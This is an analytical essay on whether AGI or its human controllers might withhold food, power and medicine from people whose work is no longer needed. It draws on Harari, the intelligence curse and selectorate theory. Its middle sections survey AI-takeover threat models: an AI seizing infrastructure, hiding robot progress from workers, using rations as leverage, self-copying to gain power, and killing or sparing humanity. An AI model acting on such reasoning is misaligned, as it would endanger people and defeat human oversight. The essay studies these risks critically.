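# Could AI or its controllers cut off people whose work they do not need?

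## The scenario and the conditions it needs

Most people get food, electricity, medicine and schooling through work, whether their own, a household member's, or that of the taxpayers who fund pensions, clinics and schools. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human workers in all or nearly all economically valuable tasks, would weaken that link. One fear is that whoever then distributes these necessities would supply only the people who help run the AI's infrastructure, such as its data centres and power plants.

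Under the scenario, a technician who replaces failed pumps in a data centre, which houses the computers that run AI, gets a food allowance, reliable power, enough medical care to keep her working, and training whenever the equipment changes. Her neighbour, a retired teacher with diabetes, gets no food, electricity or insulin, because his forty years of useful work no longer count. The treatment of a nine-year-old child in the same town depends on whether technicians will still be needed in fifteen years. If they will, feeding and teaching the child is an investment. If robots will have taken over the job by then, nobody pays for schooling, and the child eats only if a technician shares her allowance.

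The teacher and the child already do no paid work. The teacher lives on a pension, and the child depends on parents and the state. Mass unemployment alone would therefore not produce this outcome. The arrangements that now support many people without paid work would also have to fail.

### Three possible allocators

Call whoever or whatever determines who receives necessities the allocator. There are three quite different candidates.

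One is an AI that acts for itself, without instructions from any human. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, pointed out that the law already treats companies and countries as persons who can own land and go to court. Legislators could extend that status to algorithms, and an algorithm might then own a transport empire without a human master. In the town above, the AI itself would have written the list that leaves out the teacher.

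Human controllers, meaning the people, companies or governments whose instructions an AI follows, could also do the cutting off. In that case the same list exists, but a board or a ministry approved it. Harari also considered this possibility, describing a tiny elite that owns the algorithms.

The remaining possibility is that a market cuts people off without anyone writing a list of whom to exclude. The teacher's pension arrives in full every month, but he cannot live on it because the firms that run AI can outbid him for electricity and for the land on which his food grows. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this route, in which basic resources become steadily more expensive even while the economy as a whole grows richer.

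A market would only roughly reproduce the scenario, because it serves anyone who can pay, whether or not their work is needed. A shareholder who does no work can still eat well, while a technician whose work is needed may be paid too little to do so. The remedies also differ. Voters or courts might force a ministry to restore a pension, but that would not help someone whose problem is the price of electricity.

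### From the "useless class" to the "permanent underclass"

Harari brought an early version of this worry to a wide audience. Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reported on his London talk about his book *Homo Deus*. Harari argued that earlier machines competed with people mainly in manual skills, so people moved to mental work, where AI now competes as well. *A New Useless Class?* (Collins, 2018) quotes him adding that we know of no third kind of skill to move to. To replace people in a profession, an AI only has to outperform them in the narrow abilities the profession uses, which is why Harari thought a cardiologist would be easier to replace than a hunter-gatherer. He saw this process ending in a "useless class" of people who are unemployable as well as unemployed.

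Harari's political claim comes closer to the scenario. According to Nation.Africa's *Is inequality about to get worse?*, twentieth-century governments schooled and vaccinated their populations because they needed large numbers of healthy, educated soldiers and factory workers, and that need is now fading. Harari compared countries such as India and Brazil to a long train with the elite in first class. Philstar's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019) quotes his suggestion that the most efficient strategy might be to uncouple the third-class carriages and race ahead without them.

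But in the 2017 text Harari expected technology to make it feasible to feed and support people who do nothing, and he worried more about what would keep them occupied. He also expected countries to differ. The essay that Madan reposted places the real problem in large developing countries. According to a second-hand summary, *Artificial intelligence will lead to a split of people into biological castes*, he thought that elites in places with long humanist traditions and developed welfare systems, such as Britain, would keep caring for people they did not need.

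The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described how the bleaker possibility could come about. As Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* summarises their work, humans consume food and machines consume electricity, so both need scarce resources to maintain themselves. If machines, or humans with technological enhancements, become more productive by orders of magnitude, they can command a growing share of those resources, until most people fall below subsistence. Korinek thinks this is avoidable. He says the same technology could make everybody better off if there were the political will, but he does not see much of it.

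In 2025, technology workers in Silicon Valley began to talk about a "permanent underclass". The Chinese commentary *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026) traces the word "underclass" to the United States of the 1960s, where it described factory workers whom automation had left behind. By 1989, according to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, it was closer to a moral category for people who lived on welfare although they could work, and Isabel Sawhill listed crime and drug abuse among its hallmarks. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* describes the newer phrase spreading through conversations, internal emails and group chats. It notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher most often linked to the idea, appears never to have used the phrase in public. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026)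 names essays by Laine, Bear, and Trammell with Dwarkesh Patel as the inspiration.

The journalist Jasmine Sun brought the phrase "permanent underclass" to a wider audience in a *New York Times* essay in the spring of 2026. In the opening lines, which RealClearMarkets reproduces in *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026), she wrote that most people she knew in the AI industry believed that the median person was in serious trouble and had no idea what to do about it. She explained the reasoning to the political scientist Rory Truex in the interview *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*. In this scenario, once the rich can rent machines that work better and more cheaply than people, workers can no longer earn a living, and whoever owns capital at that moment stays ahead for good. Everyone else lives on welfare at best, or does menial physical labour.

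People disagree about how seriously to take this, even among those who repeat it. Sun called the phrase a meme and a hyperbole, but found that nearly all her contacts sincerely expected inequality to rise. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 of an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'" (quoted in City Journal), and Fortune (2026) reported his fear of a concentration of wealth that "will break society". City Journal also notes that by the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying of his earlier predictions about jobs that "my intuitions were just off", and that unemployment among American graduates was near 5 percent, within its normal range. The blogger Scott Alexander read the meme as status anxiety among well-paid engineers who would not be quite rich enough. Westenberg, in *The “Permanent Underclass” is a myth*, dismisses it because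 such predictions have repeatedly failed. 格隆 applies the fear to the people who hold it, arguing that today's elites have little reason to expect to stay on top because AI also destroys the advantages in information, distribution and organisation that provide their income.

None of these writers argues for the whole scenario. The meme's underclass receives welfare, and Harari's useless class has drugs and computer games. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, people do fall below subsistence, but through competition for resources, without anyone checking who services the machines. The scenario combines parts of these separate arguments, so its plausibility depends on whether those parts are compatible.

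### Wages, compute and disempowerment

A person's upkeep is the cost of the food, shelter, energy and care that keep them alive, and a subsistence wage is the lowest wage that covers it. Compute is the computing capacity on which AI runs, and economists treat it as a factor of production, like land or labour. It can hold down wages because an employer who can get an hour's work from compute and a robot for two dollars has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work. If the person's upkeep comes to six dollars for each hour they work, a two-dollar wage doesn't cover it.

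The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues report that in the United States it has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. These figures reflect a loop in which people earn by producing and then spend on what others produce. AI labour would break that loop by taking away people's earnings from work.

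A collapse in labour's share of income would not necessarily leave workers starving. Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises income a hundredfold, to 10,000, while the labour share falls to 1 percent, workers receive 100, which is more than before, even though their work hardly matters to the economy. They would be harmed if wages fell relative to the price of necessities. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a period of good wages would be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

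The same paper calls the two outcomes relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but lose their influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks rich. The scenario of the technician and the teacher is one of absolute disempowerment. Much of what people say about the permanent underclass describes a bleak and powerless but survivable life on welfare, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

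### The four conditions

For the scenario to come about, four things must hold together.

The scenario requires most people's work to earn less than their upkeep. Sun doubts that this is as close as her contacts believe. She told Truex that they extrapolate from programming, and that most jobs are unlike programming, where training data is plentiful, the context is on the computer and anyone can test whether the code runs. The economist Alex Imas, quoted in Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, expects employment to move towards nursing, teaching, hospitality and other work in which customers value having a person do it.

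People must also have no other effective claim on necessities, whether through property, votes, force or sympathy. Any one of these might be enough for the retired teacher. Borretti thinks two of them depend on work more than people realise. On his account, a group has power when it can coordinate and can also either fight or withhold work that matters. A strike by truck drivers can halt a country, but a strike by podcasters and personal chefs would have no effect, so even full employment in Imas's human-centred jobs would leave people without leverage. An uprising would also be hopeless against an AI that runs both the surveillance and the drones. Yet if people are not cut off, he thinks the most likely reason is inertia. His example is retired people, who have no jobs but are, he says, the most powerful group in every Western country, because the people with jobs and guns don't want chaos.

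Some of the people who popularised the underclass idea assume that shares in AI companies will keep their value through the transition, in which case a shareholder could live off them even if nobody needed his work. A forum essay, *On Owning Galaxies*, calls it a failure of imagination to expect property rights to survive such an upheaval. If that is right, a pension fund's AI shares would not save the teacher, but the owners would be no safer than he is.

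Someone must also control the necessities enough to withhold all four and stop others from supplying them. This condition gets too little attention. People whom AI firms no longer employ could still grow food, teach children and treat one another's illnesses, much as they do now, if they kept land, energy and tools. An allocator who wanted to cut them off would have to take those things away or make them unaffordable.

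Finally, that party must grant access only to people who serve it. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the claim that actors who earn their income from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. That gives them a reason to neglect people, but they could do so without making access depend on service. The main views of what would happen differ on these conditions as follows.

| View | Allocator | Conditions in dispute |
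| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI in control would keep only useful people | An AI acting for itself | None, but it denies that humans would be the ones in control of supply |
| Owners and governments would abandon people they do not need | Human controllers | The service test, at least in part: neglect would be enough |
| Competition would price people out | A market | Control by any one party, and the service test |
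| People would be provided for anyway | Any of the three | The absence of other claims, and the service test; some holders also doubt that work would lose its value |

The conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one's probability separately and multiply. If Borretti is right, losing valuable work weakens the power people have through votes and force. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping the laws that might have protected those workers.

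However, it is hard to combine the service test with the condition that human work is worthless. If machines can do everything, people have no service left to offer, and an allocator has reason to feed everybody or nobody. If a few human jobs remain vital, the people who do them have the leverage that Borretti attributes to truck drivers, and the technician can refuse to work until her neighbour gets his insulin. The scenario therefore needs a period in which the AI still depends on some human workers, but those workers are too easy to replace, or too closely watched, to bargain for anyone else. How long such a period could last depends largely on how soon robots can do the technician's job.

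## The view that an AI in control would keep only the people it needs

The allocator that fits the scenario most literally is an AI that acts for itself and that no human can overrule. Such an AI could keep only useful people without hating anyone. Suppose that an AI with long-term goals has taken control of a country's power stations, farms and weapons. To pursue any goal it must keep running, so it needs electricity, working chips and repairs. People still do much of the physical work that supplies these. The AI therefore has a reason to feed the technician, treat her illnesses and train her on new equipment, much as a mining company maintains its trucks. Feeding the retired teacher would use land and energy and bring the AI nothing in return, so if it cares about neither of them, it would supply only the technician.

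But an AI in that position might instead kill everyone, including the technician, or feed everyone because doing so would take a trivial share of its resources. Or it might hire the people it needs, as a company does, and be indifferent to whether anyone else eats. People who hold this view have to explain why the AI would do none of these.

### AI's dependence on human maintenance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that an AI that did this would probably doom itself too. Data centres draw their electricity from a grid with many parts that can break, and people run the power plants and make and replace the parts. GPUs, the processors that run AI models, last about five to seven years. If deliveries stopped, a data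 centre with an even mix of old and new GPUs would lose between a seventh and a fifth of them each year.

Making new GPUs requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered across the world. Much of what their engineers know is not in any manual. They learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

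AI Impacts considers several ways around this. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be confident of success without testing, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might instead coerce or persuade the engineers until it had learned their skills, which is close to what the selective view predicts. The group thinks this would be hard because the AI would have to win over all the relevant people in many countries. If the AI had no long-term goals, it might not mind dooming itself, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

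A critical commenter on the post accepts that the AI would need a habitable Earth for some time, and says the interesting question is how long. The commenter thinks the post exaggerates the obstacles because it makes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side. This criticism seems fair, since a large stock of spare chips, for example, would extend the five to seven years considerably.

The argument also shows only that an AI should avoid killing everybody too soon. It doesn't follow that the AI could keep just a few people, and the same supply chain would make that harder. The technician needs pumps, the pump factory needs steel and bearings, and the workers at every stage need farmers, lorry drivers, nurses and someone to teach their successors. An AI that wanted to feed only useful people would have to identify them all. Early on, they might include most of the working population,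 plus the relatives whose starvation would turn the workers against the AI. Their number could shrink only as machines took over more jobs.

In 2026 that process is still far from complete. People build the data centres, add chip-making capacity, expand the power supply and mine the rare earths, as the biophysicist Gregory Stock describes in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his new book. Robots have particular trouble with hand movements. In September, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) reported that a gig-work app that usually supplies line cooks was paying people to wear a camera while they did chores. Robotics companies buy such footage because robots cannot learn hand movement from the internet. If the footage works, the people who film themselves will have helped to make human hands less necessary.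 Good robot hands would not be enough on their own, because most people have perfectly capable hands and still find the particular skills hard to learn, as AI Impacts points out.

### What happens when robots can serve

Stock thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. He imagines a middling AI that gets people to build power stations, memory and advanced chips, and to dig up the minerals that are too messy for robots, while they believe it was all their own idea. Stock jokes that people already do this, and cheaply. He also thinks the two sides would have little to fight over, since machines do best in a cold vacuum and people live in a thin, wet layer on the surface of one planet.

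This supports the claim that an AI would keep people much more strongly than the claim that it would keep only some of them. The people in Stock's picture go on feeding one another, so the AI does not hand out food or decide who gets it. Servants who run their own farms and hospitals also need less from the AI than servants it has to feed.

Stock does not believe in doomsday scenarios, but he sketches how an AI that had tired of people might get rid of them. It would wait a hundred years while people trained robots to do everything people do and handed over transport, commerce and power. Then it would switch itself off without warning. Light, heat, water and transport would stop, and within months 95 percent of the population would be dead, because nobody would remember how to live without the technology. The AI would then restart and hunt down the survivors. Nearly all the deaths in this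 scenario come from the loss of necessities, but technicians lose them along with teachers. The plan also assumes that the machinery survives the collapse almost undamaged, which is hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' point about how many parts of a grid can break.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, sorts futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or an AI. In its example of unintended extinction, solar panels for machines earn more than crops, so farming stops and people starve. The paper defines AGI as a system that is superhuman in all areas of essential economic work, which is a higher bar than being able to replace workers.

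In their example of killing by an AI, a strong taboo at first forbids AGI systems from affecting anyone who has not consented. Companies therefore keep these systems in closed facilities, and the systems run businesses by instructing human employees. Many employees realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. Then a social media AI works out that its survival depends on people, who might shut it off, or die in a disaster and stop supplying its electricity. It gets hold of a copy of an AGI system, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

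In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, fewer than half of all people accept the new rulers, but the machines help them win a war that kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasant, entertaining lives under an "AGI oligarchy". The oligarchy privately builds enough robots for an economy that needs no humans, and nobody notices because people no longer have the power to investigate. Once that economy works, the AI systems harvest the living world, including the remaining people, for materials and fuel.

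Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as a possibility to avoid and don't assign it a probability. The middle of the scenario also doesn't fit the view that an AI in control would keep only the people it needs. While the oligarchy still needs people, it keeps all the survivors content to avoid another conflict, apparently regardless of what each contributes. Pacifying everyone may be easier than working out which people it needs.

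The technician would find it harder to avoid what happens at the end of the story. If an AI feeds her only because she can replace a pump, it loses that reason once a robot can do the job for less. Until then she would have good reason to strike or refuse to train the robots, so the AI would benefit from hiding its robots' progress, as it does in the story.

The AI could also make promises. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) lists genuine offers of better treatment among the ways AIs could win human allies. But once the technician's job is gone, such a promise protects her only if the AI values keeping its word or someone can still make it do so. An AI that feeds people only because they are useful, and that nobody can overrule, meets neither condition.

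### Would it keep anyone at all?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an AI that is indifferent to people to kill all of them. He gives several reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Living things contain energy that the AI could use, and even if there were plenty of energy elsewhere, the AI could take both. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a serious rival.

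Soares also considers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows. He replies that the horse population fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. He adds that cows survive partly because nobody yet knows how to turn their matter into something more useful. He argues that an AI would similarly trade with people only until it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

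Soares makes the same assumption about motives as the selective view and differs mainly on timing, because the AI he describes is already so capable that nobody is useful to it. After he and Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. He again said yes, provided that people build it with anything like modern methods and their present understanding.

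Dependence on chips and power stations gives an AI a reason to wait, but doesn't determine how long it would wait. If the AI could replace its suppliers within months, it would have little reason to set up a system of rations for them. Soares's worry about a rival AI applies especially to useful people. The engineers who can keep one superintelligence running are also among the people best placed to help build another, so the AI would have reason to fear them even while it needed them.

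### The price of sparing everyone

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the essay in a comment on it. He thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people, but put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99 percent. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing them. The main drawback of sparing people would be slower industrial growth to keep the Earth habitable, which he expected to cause a delay of about a month.

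Christiano argued that human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources (about $100 a year for the whole world) on many aims, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. With so small a share at stake, even a very faint preference for people's survival would outweigh the gain from killing them, and he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack such a preference. He thought deaths were more likely to come from wars between AIs, from a weak AI's struggle to take power, or from preferences that happened to conflict with human survival.

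Soares answered that his essay was about an AI that does not care at all. He thought that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making its goals fully match what people want. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he did not count as letting people live.

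In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replied to people who expected superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He could send it, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

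Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system matters little even to an AI that wants people to live. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

This defeats the argument from size, and Christiano could accept all of it. He claimed only that keeping people alive would take so few resources that a very weak motive would be enough, not that this would give an AI a motive. He disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky about how likely an AI is to have even a weak one.

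In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over, though he warns that the notes are low-effort and very speculative. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If they did, he sees a roughly 20 percent chance that it would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient, are locked in an industrial race with one another, or never act on such a minor priority. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding other causes of death, including the takeover itself, he expects around half of all living people to die and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25 percent. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent,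 a gap so large that the final figures mostly reflect each person's intuitions.

This debate is awkward for the selective view because neither side expects an AI to sort people by usefulness in the long run. The AI would spare both the teacher and the technician, or neither. Sorting makes most sense early, when the AI still needs some people and has only one planet's farms and power stations, so feeding eight billion people would take a significant share of its resources. Even then, Greenblatt suggests in his notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies through the transition.

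Life could also be grim for the people an AI spared. Greenblatt thinks an AI with only a very small motive to spare people might keep them alive in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans. They would have food and some power, but such a weak motive would not guarantee schooling for their children.

### Hiring people instead of rationing them

An AI that needs a pump replaced could also offer someone money to do it. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, began doing something like this in 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the startup Andon Labs gave an agent, Luna, $100,000 and a credit card to run a shop in San Francisco. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna advertised for staff on a jobs site, interviewed candidates by video call and hired two people,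 but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. Luna also found painters and contractors online, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to the Ukrainian article *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites a Bloomberg report.

By August, Luna had fired a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

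RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists early offers that included $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs that an AI might find fascinating or confusing. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* counted over 81,000 people seeking work and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand people for each agent.

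By October the site claimed more than 750,000 profiles, according to Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*. But people had posted about 87 percent of the 779 job offers examined in an analysis that Parolari cites from El País. In one case, a Hungarian artist paid a man $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired him.

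None of these agents controls anything that people need to live, and the agents' money comes from people. Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how an AI in control would behave, but they show that software can already find, instruct and pay people for physical work through ordinary markets. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up for RentAHuman without anyone threatening their food supply. If an AI can get its pumps repaired this way, it does not need to take over the farms and pharmacies, and the teacher can still get food and medicine as long as they keep serving him.

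The technician's wages might still not cover her upkeep. People who expect humans to go on trading with superintelligences often appeal to comparative advantage, the rule that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. By specialising and trading, the more productive country cuts its work from 26 hours to 25, and the less productive one from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it leaves out whether the stronger one would gain more by taking the other's land. Yudkowsky again draws a comparison with horses, pointing out that it is not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

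An AI might also prefer rations to wages because rations give it more leverage over workers. A technician with savings, a vegetable garden or generous neighbours can strike for weeks, but one who gets all her food from the AI can strike only until the food she has at home runs out.

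## The view that owners and governments would abandon people they do not need

An AI that obeys its owners could still leave people without food or medicine if the owners had no reason to supply them. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states, companies and other large organisations with a lot of resources provide for people because people bring them taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. In their view, AGI would end the taxes and profits that come from people's work and make rebellion much less dangerous. They quote OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is a slightly lower bar than replacing workers in nearly all of it.

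*The Intelligence Curse* uses the perks of Silicon Valley to illustrate how people benefit from being useful. Technology companies competed so hard for programmers that they offered stock options, free gourmet meals and a laundry service. They offered these perks because even a laundry service might stop an employee from leaving for a competitor. The paper argues that governments build schools, roads and courts for a similar reason, because richer citizens pay more tax.

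Laine had already argued in an essay, which the series includes in revised form, that AI would make capital (factories, data centres, software and the money that pays for them) a general substitute for human work. At present, rich people and companies find it hard to turn money into good work, because they often can't tell who is talented, talented people are scarce, and the best of them may care more about their art or mathematics than about pay. But anyone who can afford the chips could run copies of an AI that does research. People who already had capital would then keep their lead, and nobody else could work their way up.

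Laine gives three reasons why states came to treat people better over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and the advantage that a free and educated population gave a state over its rivals. He thinks AI would add to the wealth, affect the moral ideas in complicated ways, and remove the advantage. The curse would therefore be severe only if that advantage was a major reason for the better treatment, and whether it was is partly a question about the history of schooling.

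### Who would pay for the school

People often object that some jobs, such as teaching, will survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would probably want a human teacher. But parents who have lost their wages cannot pay school fees, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies gains nothing from what children will earn as adults. It could close their schools without losing income, even if parents wanted to keep them open. The same problem affects any work that depends on ordinary people having money to spend, including most of the human-centred jobs that Imas expects to grow.

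This incentive explains why funding for schools might stop, but the child could still learn to read. Adults without jobs would have time to teach, and the retired teacher could give her free lessons. But neither of them could make his insulin or run a power station. Schooling shows the incentive most clearly, but medicine and electricity would be much harder to replace if the powerful stopped paying for them.

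A reader of an early version of the argument pointed out that closing a school is harder than never building one. Many of the oil-rich countries that neglect their people were poor before they found oil. In a rich country, parents would notice that a school had been taken away from them. If AI brought in enormous revenue, modest welfare would also be a cheap way for the government to avoid unrest.

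### Why AI could be worse than oil

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. A rentier state gets most of its income from such a resource and little from taxing its people's work. Some rentier states have neglected their people and others have built generous welfare systems, but Drago and Laine think they all face a temptation to neglect their people.

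They expect the temptation to be stronger with AI. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, whereas AI and robots could eventually do that work too. Oil can also run out or lose its market, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI would keep improving, so its owners would have no such reason.

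*The Intelligence Curse* also compares the owners of AI to rentier states, which invest just enough to get the oil out of the ground, onto trucks and out to the ports. While robots remain poor at physical work, the owners might likewise pay for manual labour and little else. In the technician's case, they would train her to replace pumps and repair the road to the data centre. As robots improved, they would spend less on her too.

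Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided on average 11.5 percent of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues look more like these three countries' than like the OECD average.

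That is a useful measure of how much a government still depends on its people's taxes, but Norway's place on the list shows that a government can depend on oil and still treat its people well. The figure could also rise because other revenue fell. If a government collects 100, of which 11.5 comes from companies, and automation halves the rest, the corporate share rises to about 21 percent even though companies pay no more than before. This government might cut the teacher's pension because it had become poorer, while the intelligence curse concerns governments that could afford the pension and choose not to pay it.

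### Would the people in control care anyway?

Drago and Laine write that powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart". A reader objected that this isn't literally true, because you generally could not pay a legislator $400 to kill someone who pays no taxes and doesn't vote, even if the legislator were certain to get away with it. The United States also accepted great damage to tax-paying businesses during the Covid pandemic, although most of the people at risk of dying were old.

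Other readers replied that people who would never kill anyone tolerate a lot of harm at a distance. One suggested that most shoppers would rather buy a $5 T-shirt made by a child on starvation wages than a $100 one made locally by someone on a good salary. Another pointed to the expanded child tax credit that the United States introduced in 2021. It lifted 3.7 million children out of poverty, and the first payments cut by a quarter the share of low-income families with children that did not have enough food. Congress let the credit lapse, and child poverty rose again.

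The tax credit shows that a rich democracy can let children go hungry without anyone wishing them harm. But the intelligence curse doesn't easily explain this case, because those children were future workers and taxpayers. Congress already had the incentive to support them that AGI is supposed to remove, and it still stopped paying. Such incentives may therefore protect people less than Drago and Laine suppose, in which case losing them would also change less.

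Helping people could also become very cheap. In the first version of his essay, Laine imagined American billionaires giving 1 percent of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth, measured by how much it could buy of what humans need, would have to double sixteen times before this could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. That is growth of roughly 70,000 times, but it would take only several years if AI made the economy double every few months. Laine worried more about a static society under a permanent ruling caste than about hunger. He allowed, however, that even material comfort could be at risk if growth were slower or the transition disempowered much of the world.

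Christiano argued that an AI with even a very faint preference for human survival might spare everyone. There is little doubt that some human controllers would have such a preference, since people already give to strangers who can do nothing for them. The more important questions are whether the generous controllers would control enough of the food, medicine and electricity, and whether they would keep giving for as long as people needed it.

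### From neglect to reward for service

A government can neglect everyone it doesn't need without making food conditional on service. Selectorate theory, an account of how leaders stay in power, offers a reason why it might take that further step. Its creators, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, use it to explain why some governments promote public welfare while others support cronies. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, such as a majority of voters in a democracy or a few generals in a dictatorship. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explains that the leader has to give the coalition just enough that its members would not gain by switching to a rival.

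Leaders can pay in two ways. Public goods, such as clean air or a free press, benefit everybody. Private goods, such as cash or a luxury flat, go only to members of the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the leader's budget as follows, with the letter t here standing for the tax rate:

R + N × t × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

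The left side is the government's income. R is revenue that needs little work from the population, such as oil money or foreign aid. The rest is tax from N residents, whose output f(g) rises with the amount of public goods, g, because healthy and informed people produce more. The right side is the leader's spending, which is the price p of public goods times their amount, plus a private reward z for each of the W coalition members. The leader can use anything left over as they like.

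Suppose a country has 1,000 residents, and schools and clinics for all of them cost 1,000 and are worth 5 to each person. A ruler who needs only 10 supporters can give each a private reward worth 5, for a total of 50. A ruler who needs 500 would have to spend 2,500 on such rewards, so schools and clinics are the cheaper way to keep their support. Now suppose that educated, healthy residents together pay an extra 1,200 in tax. Both rulers would then fund the schools and clinics, because the extra tax exceeds the cost. If AI takes over the residents' work and the extra tax disappears, only the ruler who needs 500 supporters still has a reason to fund the schools and clinics.

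AGI would remove the financial return on keeping people healthy and educated, but the harm from this intelligence curse would depend on how many people the ruler needed to stay in power.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith offer some evidence about necessities in *Tanzania’s Economic and Political Performance*, which compares districts by how many supporters the president needed there. Districts where fewer were needed got more private goods, such as maize vouchers and new roads, while those where more were needed got better access to health care and more homes connected to electricity. Food vouchers are easy to give to some households and withhold from others, so food may be the necessity a ruler can most easily use as a reward. But the study concerns how a government divided benefits between districts, and households that got no maize vouchers could still grow or buy food.

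The theory also explains why supporters might accept modest rewards. A rival can offer them a great deal to change sides, but once in power he may replace them with people he likes better. If 1,000 people are eligible and the new ruler needs only 10, each has a 1 percent chance of a lasting place. Current supporters are therefore reluctant to risk their places, so the ruler can keep more of the money.

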